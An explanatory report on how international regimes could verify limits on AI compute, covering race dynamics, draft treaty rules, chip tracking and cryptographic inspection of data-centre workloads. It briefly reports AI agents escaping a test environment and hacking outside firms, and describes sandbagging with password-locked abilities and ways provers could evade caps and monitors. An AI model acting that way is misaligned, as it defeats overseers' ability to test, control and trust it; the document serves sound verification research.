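# Verification regimes for AI compute: their design, how long they would last, and how to use the time they buy

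## What is a compute verification regime, and what is it meant to buy?

A compute verification regime is a set of rules, inspections, devices and institutions through which rival states or companies check that each of them is keeping to agreed limits on the computing power behind advanced AI. The closest existing equivalent is nuclear inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries which enrich uranium for power stations do not also enrich it for bombs. Nothing comparable exists for AI as of late 2026, so any judgement about how such a regime would perform has to rest on design studies, a few prototypes, calculations about chips and precedents from arms control.

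In AI, "compute" means processing power, nearly all of which now comes from specialised chips housed by the thousand in data centres. Engineers measure computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and give the size of a training run as its total FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often express a stock of them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance.

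The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training creates or changes a model by processing an enormous amount of data and adjusting the numbers, called weights, that make up the model. Inference runs the finished model to get outputs, and a company with many users runs many copies at once.

### Why chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone who has them can easily copy them, and a state that wanted to restrict an algorithm would have to police conversations. Compute is easier to control because it requires chips, which are physical objects made by very few firms. A large cluster of chips fills a building and draws a great deal of power, so outsiders can find it. A government can deny someone chips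 by blocking shipments, and inspectors can count chips and calculate how many operations they can perform.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip features, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic. It also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, which is fewer than the number of cars registered in a large European country.

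A compute verification regime matters only if developers need the chips, and so far they do. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* estimates that training compute for frontier models has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade.

Compute is only a proxy for how dangerous an AI system is. Sastry and colleagues concede that some specialised systems could be dangerous while using little of it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, writes that once somebody has trained a dangerous model, its weights can spread without a trace and run on consumer graphics cards. Controls on chips are therefore most effective before a model has been trained. They may also become less effective each year, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute (algorithmic progress).

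### Agreement, verification, enforcement

Discussions of AI treaties often conflate agreement, verification and enforcement. If the United States and China each promised to keep every training run below 10²⁶ FLOP, that promise would be the agreement. Verification is how each side finds out whether the other is keeping the promise, through inspectors, chip registers, sensors and informants. Enforcement is what follows a breach.

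*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between coordination, verification and enforcement in arms control, where no court or police force has authority over the states involved. A treaty lets states coordinate, and some treaties add a verification regime so that states can see more of each other's conduct. It is still up to the states to respond to cheating, whether through sanctions, weapons programmes of their own or military action.

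Any of the three can fail while the others hold. Late in 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions involving AI, but their agreement lacks verification. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In Syria, enforcement failed. The ban on chemical weapons was clear and much of the world condemned Bashar al-Assad for using them, yet Brundage and colleagues observe that he suffered minimal consequences.

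A regime can also perfectly verify compliance with the wrong rule. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that proving a model was trained with fewer than some number of operations does not show that the model is safe. Somebody has to make the case for safety separately.

In practice, verification overlaps a little with judging compliance and with enforcement. A treaty can count a state's refusal to admit inspectors as a breach, even though the refusal doesn't reveal what the state was hiding. Baker and colleagues cite nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent for presuming the worst in such cases. A chip that reports on its own activity and shuts down on remote command can be used for both verification and enforcement. For such devices, they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

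### Why rivals race when both would rather not

Two rivals who both want to slow down may still not do so because, Shavit argues, each may have no way of telling whether the other is matching its caution. The table below shows this problem with illustrative numbers. States A and B each choose to restrain themselves or to race, and each cell gives the value of the outcome to A, then to B.

| | B restrains | B races |
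|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both states do best when both hold back. A state that races while the other holds back gains a lead, but its system is hurried and possibly dangerous. The worst outcome for a state is to hold back alone. It falls behind and, as Baker and colleagues note, may have done little to reduce the risk, since an insecure system built elsewhere can still harm it.

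Suppose A cannot see what B is doing and thinks there is a probability q that B is restraining itself. On average, restraint is worth 3q to A, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Restraint is the better choice only if q is above one half. So two states that both rank mutual restraint first will still race if each thinks the other is probably racing. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

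Suppose a verification regime would catch B racing with probability p, early enough for A to start racing too before it loses ground. If B races, A's average payoff from restraint rises from 0 to p, so restraint is now worth 3q + p(1 − q) overall. With p at 90%, restraint is A's better choice once the probability q that B restrains exceeds one in eleven, so A needs very little trust in B.

The real payoffs may be less favorable to restraint than this. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, which in the table means raising the payoff for racing alone from 2 to 4. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does, so A would cheat even if it were certain that B would not. Detection, however reliable, deters A only if B would respond. If B catches A with probability p and responds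 by racing too, secret racing gives A an average payoff of 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p, compared with 3 for restraint, so racing is worse once p exceeds one third. If the payoff for racing alone is 10, as it might be for a state that expected lasting military dominance, the threshold rises to seven ninths, or about 78%.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists detection, deterrence and confidence-building as the uses of verification. The regime works by building confidence if states are in an assurance game, and by deterring cheating if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Deterrence requires more of the regime. Nobody knows which game the United States and China are in. Brundage and colleagues write that states may cheat to gain an edge, and also because they assume others already are.

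The table also treats the two sides as equals. mtslive, in *America First*, objects that only one country can currently produce a frontier model, and that the need for coordination rests on the idea that China might otherwise overtake the United States. The objection is partly right, because a leader can slow down alone while its lead lasts, but after that the table applies again.

### Bought time

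A compute verification regime would mainly delay the development of dangerous AI capabilities. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, calls time "the commodity in shortest supply" for keeping AI under control. The delay is the difference between when developers reach some dangerous capability under the regime and when they would have reached it without the regime, so the length of an agreement is a poor measure of it.

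Suppose that when the parties sign, the capability is three years away at the normal pace, and that the agreement lasts exactly two years.

| Path | Progress made in years 0–2 | Pace after year 2 | Capability arrives | Time bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 2 years' worth | normal | year 3 | – |
| Full freeze | none | normal | year 5 | 2 years |
| Limits halve the pace | 1 year's worth | normal | year 4 | 1 year |
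| Limits halve the pace, unused chips pile up | 1 year's worth | double | year 3 | none |
| Full freeze, chip factories stop expanding | none | three-quarters | year 6 | 3 years |

The fourth path is the troubling one because the whole delay is lost. Research on methods continued under the limits and chips kept accumulating, so developers could use both at once when the agreement lapsed. The field calls such a stockpile an overhang. On the last path, the agreement reached further up the supply chain, so developers ended up with less hardware than they would otherwise have had, and a two-year treaty produced a three-year delay.

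Only one of the two dates is ever observed. The other is a guess about what would have happened otherwise, which makes it easy to overstate the delay. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer in July 2026 that a security incident had forced the company to pause training. A treaty that took effect during such a pause would not at first delay OpenAI any further. Claims of delay need a baseline but often lack one. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies and says this alone could suffice for "many years of delay", but it gives no baseline for that figure.

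The value of delay also depends entirely on how people use it. A further question is whether delay could amount to a theory of victory, meaning a plausible way to reach a state where the risk stays low for good.

### From verifiable claims to "Pacing the Frontier"

The idea that outsiders might check what AI developers do took shape in a 2020 paper by Brundage and colleagues, which grew out of an April 2019 workshop. Companies were publishing ethical principles at the time, but Brundage and colleagues argued that nobody could tell whether they kept them. They asked developers to make verifiable claims, meaning claims precise enough for evidence to support or refute. Most of the paper's ten recommendations concerned things like audits and bounties for finding flaws, and an appendix discussed arms control. Two of the recommendations related to compute. One was that industry and academia develop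 security features for AI chips, and the other was that at least one laboratory measure in great detail the computing power used by a single project.

Shavit turned this into a design. He called the inspected party the Prover and the inspector the Verifier, and he assumed that the Prover would cheat whenever it could still appear compliant. His scheme has three parts. Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights held in its memory. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data and settings, and inspectors check a random sample of chips to confirm that the transcript would have produced the snapshots. The chip-making countries track every chip sold, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

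Shavit used the nuclear case as a precedent because the same centrifuges can make fuel for reactors and for bombs, much as the same chips can train helpful and harmful models. He acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of chips were already in circulation by 2023, many without the security features his scheme needs, and he listed the problems his scheme left unsolved.

Since then the work has grown into a small field. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper from a major machine-learning conference, describes AI verification as a research agenda that emerged only recently. Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could eventually become confident in verification, but that people could probably still circumvent the technical parts until research had advanced considerably. Some hardware now exists. In *AI Verification is needed for the US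 & China to pace AI development*, Amodo reports a pilot that recomputes work done on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds such equipment, so it has an interest in the field's success.

An open letter took the subject beyond research papers. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, employees of the leading AI developers published "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and later more than 1,300. In the text, which thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the signers worry about automated AI R&D, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. They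 warn that this could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competitive pressure keeps each company and each country from slowing down alone. They write that society may need "the option to buy time".

The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would require, but it does not ask for a slowdown. This limited request helps explain why Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki signed it, and why both companies endorsed it. By a rough count based on LinkedIn headcounts, about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could mean this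 summer's break-outs or the end of humanity. thezvi replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and that it was the right choice.

"Pacing" is no clearer. In a 2026 report, the think tank IFP splits the letter's argument into three claims: that companies are close to automating their own research, that this would be dangerous, and that an option to pace is a good answer. It finds some empirical support for the first and thinks the other two rest more on qualitative argument. IFP proposes specifying which automated research activities pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. Once a company crossed a threshold, its chips and staff would be steered towards safety work or towards putting existing systems to wider use. AI progress paced in this way might still be much faster than it is today, but this would be consistent with buying time because full automation might have made it faster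 still. IFP does not settle which activities should count or where the thresholds should lie, and a treaty would have to define both before inspectors had anything to check.

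## What rules could it enforce, and what would each side have to prove?

Inspectors can verify a rule only after it has been restated as a claim that the prover, the party under inspection, could show to be true. For example, a state might promise to keep every training run below 10²⁶ FLOP. It can open its largest data centre and show that no run there exceeded the limit, but the promise covers all of its chips, including any it has not mentioned. The state therefore also has to show that it has no other chips capable of such a run, which is much harder than showing that it does have them.

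*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes two things a state may have to prove when it gives information to another state. One is that the information is authentic, meaning true as far as the sender knows, and the other is that it is complete, meaning that the sender has held nothing back. A state that receives a research finding can replicate it, but may never learn whether the sender did other research in secret. Nuclear inspectors draw much the same distinction. A declaration about compute is authentic if it accurately describes what the declared chips did, and complete if it leaves out no chips.

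How much the prover must show on each count depends on the rule. The table starts with the rules that would constrain developers least.

| Rule | Claim the prover must establish | What the verifier must see | What stays uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices and transparency | We have reported every serious incident, large data centre and major training run | The reports, and its own intelligence to compare them with | All development and use |
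| Tests before deployment | The model in service is the one you tested, and it did not hide its abilities | The tests, the model's identity, and often how the developer trained it | Training, and use inside the company before release |
| Cap on training runs | No run on any of our chips passed the limit, and none secretly continued an earlier run | Every large cluster, and either its wiring or its records | Better methods, smaller runs, all inference |
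| Inference only | None of our chips is changing a model's weights | Enough of each cluster's activity to rule out training | Whatever existing models do, including research |
| Limits on automated AI R&D | Our AI systems do no more AI research than the rule allows | The content of their work, or a summary it can trust | Research by people |
| Halt to chip production | None of our factories makes AI chips | Factories, their suppliers and their output | Every chip that already exists |
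| Near-total halt, chips in monitored sites | All but our smallest clusters are in these buildings doing permitted work, and nobody is doing banned research | Chips, workloads, factories and researchers | Small clusters, permitted uses of existing models |

Some rules further down the table are easier to verify than rules above them. A halt to chip production would probably require the world to give up far more than a limit on automated research would, yet a verifier could check most of it by watching a small number of factories. The verifier would have to know what AI systems all over a country were working on to check the limit on research.

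### Which agreements states could verify

States might agree on more than limits to AI development. Harack and colleagues sort possible agreements into five families: transferring knowledge, transferring resources such as chips, pooling resources for a common goal, preparing for emergencies, and regulating how people develop and use AI. They judge whether states could verify an example of each today and after five years of serious effort.

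Verification works best for joint projects that pool resources. International institutions normally give their members enough information to see where resources go, so states could already check that a joint project was using their chips and money as agreed. States can also verify transfers of chips, or of knowledge about risks, today, but the sender must accept some risk that the recipient will misuse them. Better technology would reduce that risk only slightly.

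To prepare for emergencies, states would build a shared system that detects dangerous computations and responds to them. They could not verify such a system today but might be able to in five years. Much of the difficulty is political. A mechanism for shutting down a runaway AI system could also let an enemy shut down a country's data centres in wartime. But if small groups of states could veto its use, they might block it in a real emergency.

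In the regulation family, rules about computations in data centres, which include most of the rules in the table, can't be verified today but should become verifiable within five years. Rules about AI-enabled weapons would still be hard to verify then, because the devices move around and armed forces are unlikely to let rivals examine them closely.

The "no" for today is better supported than the "yes" for five years' time. Harack and colleagues deliberately made the problem hard by assuming that developers could train a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms might improve rapidly, and that treaties might have to cover even secret military uses. A scheme that works under those assumptions should also work in easier conditions. But several of their schemes rely on a neutral data centre, which both sides would inspect without being able to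 read each other's secrets. They acknowledge that some of its security problems have no publicly known robust solution.

### Reports and tests

Reporting rules are the easiest to agree on because the reporting side decides what to reveal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) contains a draft treaty and a hypothetical series of stages that begins with such rules. The United States and China would exchange confidential yearly disclosures about their most consequential AI systems. These would cover each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the location and capacity of data centres, but not weights or algorithms. Each side would also warn the other before major training runs and deployments.

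States have a poor record of meeting similar duties. Harack and colleagues point out that states have failed to report consistently during major health emergencies, despite the World Health Organization's rules, and that the Soviet Union tried to keep the Chernobyl meltdown secret. A verifier with satellites and informants may catch a false report, but a missing one is harder to notice. A state could also file every report honestly and still develop AI as fast as before. Reporting is still useful preparation for a later, stricter treaty, which would need a list of data centres to start from.

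A rule that developers must test models before deployment demands much more proof, though it sounds nearly as light. The developer first has to show that the model its customers use is the one the verifier tested. A fingerprint, a short code that identifies a particular model, could establish this. The developer also has to show that the test measured what the model can really do. Models can underperform on purpose, called sandbagging, and a developer could build one that reveals an ability only in response to a password.

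To deal with this, Harack and colleagues suggest combining the test with an examination of the training plan (the data, algorithm and settings) and proof that this plan produced the model. For instance, if a rule forbade training on data about chemical weapons, inspectors could look for that data in the plan and then test the finished model for the knowledge. Inspectors enforcing a rule about deployment would thus end up examining training, where the developer's most valuable secrets are.

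Even a perfect test can only be run after a model has been built, so if the model fails, its developer can still use it internally and a thief can still steal it. A test also cannot settle whether a model should help with a request when the answer depends on who is asking. A request to find security holes in a bank's software may come from the bank's security staff or from criminals, and the model may have no way to tell.

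### Caps on training runs

Inspectors could verify a cap on training bluntly or in fine detail. In the blunt version, the parties arrange their hardware so that very large training runs become slow and expensive, and inspectors check only the arrangement. Scher and Thiergart (2024), cited by Harack and colleagues, estimate that the right arrangement could make forbidden work about a hundred times more expensive. Inspectors learn almost nothing about what the hardware is computing, so even a military might accept this approach. But a determined state could pay the extra cost, and the arrangement would also slow work the treaty permits.

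A true ban needs the detailed version, in which the verifier checks the computation itself. It could do so at any of several points:

- Before training, it could examine the plan and then issue a licence that unlocks the chips.
- During training, it could look for dangerous abilities as they emerge, though only with tests quick and cheap enough to repeat many times.
- After training, it could check the whole record thoroughly, but by then the forbidden model would exist.

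Provers may prefer the late check anyway, because a delay between a computation and its inspection helps them protect secrets.

The wording of a cap matters as much as the number. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP per job, and a developer runs ten jobs of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, each starting from the previous job's final weights. Each job is legal, but together they produce a model with nine times the permitted training. To close this loophole, Harack and colleagues suggest requiring a developer who claims to be training a new model to declare a verifiable source of random numbers for its starting weights. Inspectors could then compare an early snapshot of the model with those numbers to check whether it was trained from scratch.

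A cap also leaves the verifier little time to react. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours and 10²⁶ FLOP in about twelve days. An inspector who visited once a year would have to reconstruct what happened from records, so the verifier needs either continuous monitoring or records that the prover cannot falsify.

### Inference only, and limits on AI research

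If all new training were banned, the parties would not have to argue about how large a run was. The prover would claim that its chips only run finished models and never change the models' weights. Scher and colleagues note that training, at least with the methods of 2025, needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so a cluster with slow cables could be limited to inference.

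Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model for a new purpose, would be hard to restrict because it can take very little compute. Harack and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to govern fully once a model's weights have spread widely. A state could more plausibly prove that certain hardware is never used for fine-tuning, or that a particular model never leaves a few guarded buildings.

An inference-only rule also lets people use existing models for anything the models can do, including AI research. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing systems did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much. That judgement is more than a year old, and IFP's more recent report gives some reason to doubt that it still holds.

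To verify a limit on automated research, the verifier would have to know what a model is working on as well as which model is running. A system fixing the training code for a hospital's scan reader may look the same from outside as one fixing the training code for the next frontier model. Harack and colleagues argue that rules on use are generally harder to enforce than rules on development because people use models in many places and for many purposes, the records are more private, and a small amount of forbidden use may be enough to do harm, so inspectors have to examine most use. Most methods of proving what a model computed are also many times slower than the computation itself.

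Instead of forbidding certain research, negotiators could make the problem easier by allowing only approved models to run and approving only those too weak to do that research. The prover would then have to show which model was on which chips, and inspectors would not need to read anyone's conversations. This works only if the approved models really are too weak, so it becomes less useful the longer states wait. Scher and colleagues similarly argue for acting early, because once a model can cause a catastrophe through inference alone, a treaty has to control inference as well as training.

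### A strict regime in treaty form

Scher and colleagues have drafted a fifteen-article treaty for a near-total halt. It is meant to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they describe as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people can do so safely, which they think might take decades. They chose cautious limits, in keeping with their institute's warnings of extinction. They call the numbers best guesses and concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

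The treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit its code and data and then get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. These runs may use only methods from an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. For further training of a finished model, the ban starts at 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the weights of many were public. A treaty could not stop people from running those models, but it might stop them from making large improvements.

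The main limit was slightly below the training compute of some models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. States have previously accepted limits below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

The rules on chips follow from the training limits. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues assume that each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. At that speed, sixteen chips would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unregistered cluster just under the limit could therefore do small training runs in secret, but a banned run would be impractical.

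Each government has 120 days to find these clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register of their locations, chip types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction, so nobody can write chips off and then repair them in secret. Companies can keep their chips and use them remotely, and large data centres can stay where they are. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic, because the schedule in the treaty's own appendix for tracking down clusters of 16 to 100 chips runs into the second year.

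If inspectors cannot tell what a set of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off until it can show that the work is permitted. This puts the burden of proof on the owner, whereas under most rules a verifier that cannot settle a question is left with only a suspicion. The treaty likewise presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

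Limits on chips would soon lose their effect if researchers kept finding ways to do more with less compute, so the treaty also restricts research. The restrictions cover better methods of training general-purpose AI, training methods designed to evade the limits, and better AI chips and ways of making them. A technical body decides which of this research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis remains legal. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work in the restricted fields, track where they work, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

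Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because so few people do the work. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps hundreds of them critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a small group with ordinary computers could pursue an entirely different approach to machine intelligence. A state can show inspectors a building full of chips, but it has no comparable way to show that none of its citizens is working on a better algorithm. Harack and colleagues also expect checks on people to give much less certainty than checks on hardware. The research ban is probably the least verifiable part of the treaty, even though the limits on chips depend on it.

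Two bodies would run the regime. The Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, sets policy by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, does the daily work. It tests models trained within the limits to see whether the limits are still low enough. It can propose changes and authorise larger training runs for purposes such as self-driving cars. When delay would be dangerous, the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

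Scher and colleagues present the need for consensus as protection against pressure to relax the rules, but it would also let the United States or China block a lasting reduction in the limit if better methods made 10²⁴ FLOP dangerous. The problem is worse for inspections of suspected secret sites. The host must give access within 24 hours of the Council's decision, but the Council decides by consensus. As the text is drafted, either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory. Each would still have its own intelligence services, and the treaty forbids interference with the other side's satellites and other remote sensing.

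### Stopping the factories

Scher and colleagues would let chip factories keep running under supervision, but the AI researcher David Krueger would close them. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca, he said the most robust way to stop the development of more powerful AI was to stop making the chips and to stop building and maintaining the factories that make them, as opposed to a "more complicated and less robust system of technical verification". He said this was his personal view and that stopping production would provide some breathing room. He also mentioned milder measures, such as limiting chips to a list of permitted AI systems and tracking the chips' locations in case governments need to recall them.

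Krueger is right that the claim would be simpler to check. Scher and colleagues report that most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run. Inspectors would need to check what those plants produce, because some of the same processes also make smartphone chips. But current AI chips are easy to recognise by their large memory and specialised circuits, and inspectors would not need to understand any computation. China's growing domestic supply chain would need inspectors too.

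But a halt to production leaves in place the roughly 20 million frontier chips that already exist. That stock would shrink as chips failed, and Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip typically lasts only a few years. Chips might last longer under a halt, since owners could no longer replace them with better ones and would have more reason to repair them. On its own, a halt would therefore mainly stop growth at first and become a strict limit only later. This can still be valuable, as in the earlier example of a two-year freeze that gained three years.

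The world's losses would depend on how literally governments took Krueger's proposal. If factories stopped making AI chips but kept making other products, the world would mainly lose the AI services that new chips would have run, including harmless ones in medicine and industry. If governments also stopped maintaining the factories, they would lose the capacity to make other advanced chips there, such as those in phones. The harsher version has a security benefit, because a working factory could resume making AI chips soon after a treaty collapsed. Scher and colleagues estimate that a state might need a decade or more to rebuild the necessary infrastructure, but only if governments had gone beyond halting production and decommissioned both the existing chips and the supply chain. They do not think the longer breakout time is clearly worth shutting off all AI chips, because they expect that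 inspectors could track the chips and verify their use.

That expectation is the main disagreement with Krueger, and for now the evidence favours him, since Harack and colleagues judge that nobody can yet verify rules about computations in data centres. But the two proposals are more similar than they appear. The draft treaty already halts production at any factory that inspectors cannot monitor, and it lets the Executive Council cap the number of new AI chips each year at enough to replace old ones and allow modest growth. If the checks on chip use did not work, the treaty would require the parties to switch off the chips they could not verify, a more drastic step than Krueger proposed.

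## How could inspectors tell what a data centre's chips are doing?

When a state declares a data centre and lets inspectors in, they can count the chips, but a chip training a forbidden model looks much like one running a model for customers. The inspectors therefore have to check that the operator's declaration of what the chips did is both authentic and complete. Chips at undeclared sites are a separate problem.

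The UN Scientific Advisory Board wrote in 2025 that states could verify, immediately or in the near future, how much compute an operator has and how it divides that compute between training and inference. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that such totals are not enough, because a verifier who knows that a site spends 80% of its time on inference still doesn't know which models it runs or what they are doing. Cankaya therefore proposes recording evidence of every computation and checking a small random sample. The paper is a working draft from June 2026, published to invite corrections, but it describes a check from start to finish.

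### One check from start to finish

The scheme depends on hashes, which are short codes calculated from data. The same data always give the same hash, and nobody can feasibly work back from a hash to the data or find different data with the same hash. When the prover gives the verifier the hash of a record, cryptographers call it a commitment, because the prover can no longer change the record unnoticed, even though the verifier has never seen it.

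Take a single question that a customer sends to a chatbot in a monitored data centre:

1. The question travels along an optical fibre to a group of servers, and the answer travels back. A network tap, a device attached to the fibre, copies all the traffic. It cannot tell where the question begins or ends. It cuts the stream into chunks, calculates a hash for each chunk and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
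2. The prover stores the traffic and writes a manifest of what it was. An entry might say that the chunks between two given times contain a certain model's answer to a certain request.
3. Days or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks the prover to account for them. One happens to cover the customer's question.
4. The prover feeds the stored traffic into a sealed group of machines inside its own building, along with the model and its settings. The machines hash the traffic again and compare the result with the hash that the verifier holds.
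5. The machines run the same model on the same question and compare the answer with the recorded one. This is re-execution.
6. Software checks whether the work was allowed, for instance whether it was inference and whether the model is on an approved list.
7. The machines release a result. If everything matches, it need contain no more than the hashes they checked, so the verifier never sees the question, the answer or the model's weights.

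If the prover cannot produce the traffic, or the traffic does not match the hash, the prover fails the check. If re-execution gives a different answer, the cause may be a false record or a technical fault, and the two sides have to investigate. Cankaya does not specify how they would do so, but warns that a treaty would soon collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a breach, and that it would deter little if the prover could always blame violations on bugs.

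Because the prover has to keep the evidence, the verifier can recheck old records with better software. A state that cheats could therefore be caught later by inspection tools that didn't exist when it cheated.

Inspectors could check training in much the same way. The sealed machines would re-run the training between two snapshots, like those Shavit's scheme collects, and check whether the result matches the later one. Researchers are already building such checks for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model and want proof that it did the work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that divides a model's layers into blocks and commits to the values passing between them, so that the customer can choose which blocks and training steps to re-run. *ReplayAudit* (2026) examines how sealed records of a run's progress could help an auditor decide which stretches to repeat.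 But a company that cuts corners is a much weaker opponent than a state. Training a frontier model also involves far heavier traffic between servers than inference does, so the taps would have to handle that traffic or enclose a whole training cluster.

### Checking without trusting the other side's chips

A tap built by the verifier might leak the prover's secrets, and one built by the prover might report false hashes. A chip that both sides trusted would solve this problem, but Cankaya thinks researchers should give very low priority to developing one. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the distribution of trace chemicals in its silicon. This doesn't alter the chip's layout, and even an electron microscope is very unlikely to reveal it. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rivals could both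 trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

Cankaya instead proposes that each side use its own chips and watch everything the other side's chips send. This relies on optical splitters, which copy the signal in one fibre into two. The simplest kind is two strands of glass fused together, so either side can inspect it under a microscope and confirm that it contains no electronics.

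The verifier supplies the tap, and a splitter on the tap's outgoing fibre gives the prover a copy of every hash. The prover calculates the same hashes from its stored traffic, so it would notice any extra data. The timing of the light pulses could still carry a message, so the prover's equipment receives the hashes and re-sends them at times it chooses. That equipment could tamper with the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the re-sent signal to the verifier's equipment for comparison. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a similar design and adds a way to produce random numbers that neither side controls. Each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them.

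Inside the sealed room, each side has its own computer. Both receive the same data, and nothing leaves the room until they reach the same verdict. A processor simple enough for a government to trust is far too slow to run a large model, so a fast, untrusted machine reruns the model instead. This machine receives the inputs but not the prover's claimed answer, so it can match that answer only by doing the computation. The simple, trusted processor then compares the two answers.

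Both sides still have to trust the walls and the wiring, because the scheme works only if the servers have no other link to the outside world. Guards and cameras would therefore have to watch who enters and what they touch. Sensors would monitor for suspicious radio or sound signals and transmit only an alarm. Nobody has yet tested the full arrangement, and *Fingerprinting* describes its device as a design that still needs experiments.

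### How many records must the verifier check?

A large site might produce billions of records a month, yet a few hundred checks can be enough. Suppose a fraction f of the records is illicit and the verifier checks n of them at random. A single check misses the illicit work with probability 1 − f, so all n checks miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one illicit record is therefore

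P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of the records are illicit and the verifier checks 300, all the checks miss with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the chance of detection is about 95%. Smaller violations need more checks:

| Illicit share of records | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 96% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 27% |

The number of checks needed does not depend on the total number of records, so a site ten times as large needs no more checks. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, estimates that re-running 3,200 requests would take about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, assuming about 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per request and a model that uses 100 billion of its weights for each token. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would finish in just over an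 hour.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The prover commits to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will pick, and the choice is truly random.
- The records cover everything the chips did, because a sample says nothing about work that nobody recorded.
- A check recognises illicit work whenever it meets it. If it did so only half the time, 300 checks would catch a 1% violation with a probability of 78%, not 95%.
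- The records represent similar amounts of computing. If one record covered a chatbot answer and another covered a month of training, 1% of the records could contain most of the work.

Sampling also works only if the forbidden activity is fairly common. A large training run uses many chip-hours, so sampling suits a cap on training. It would almost certainly miss one forbidden answer among a billion, so it is poorly suited to some rules on use.

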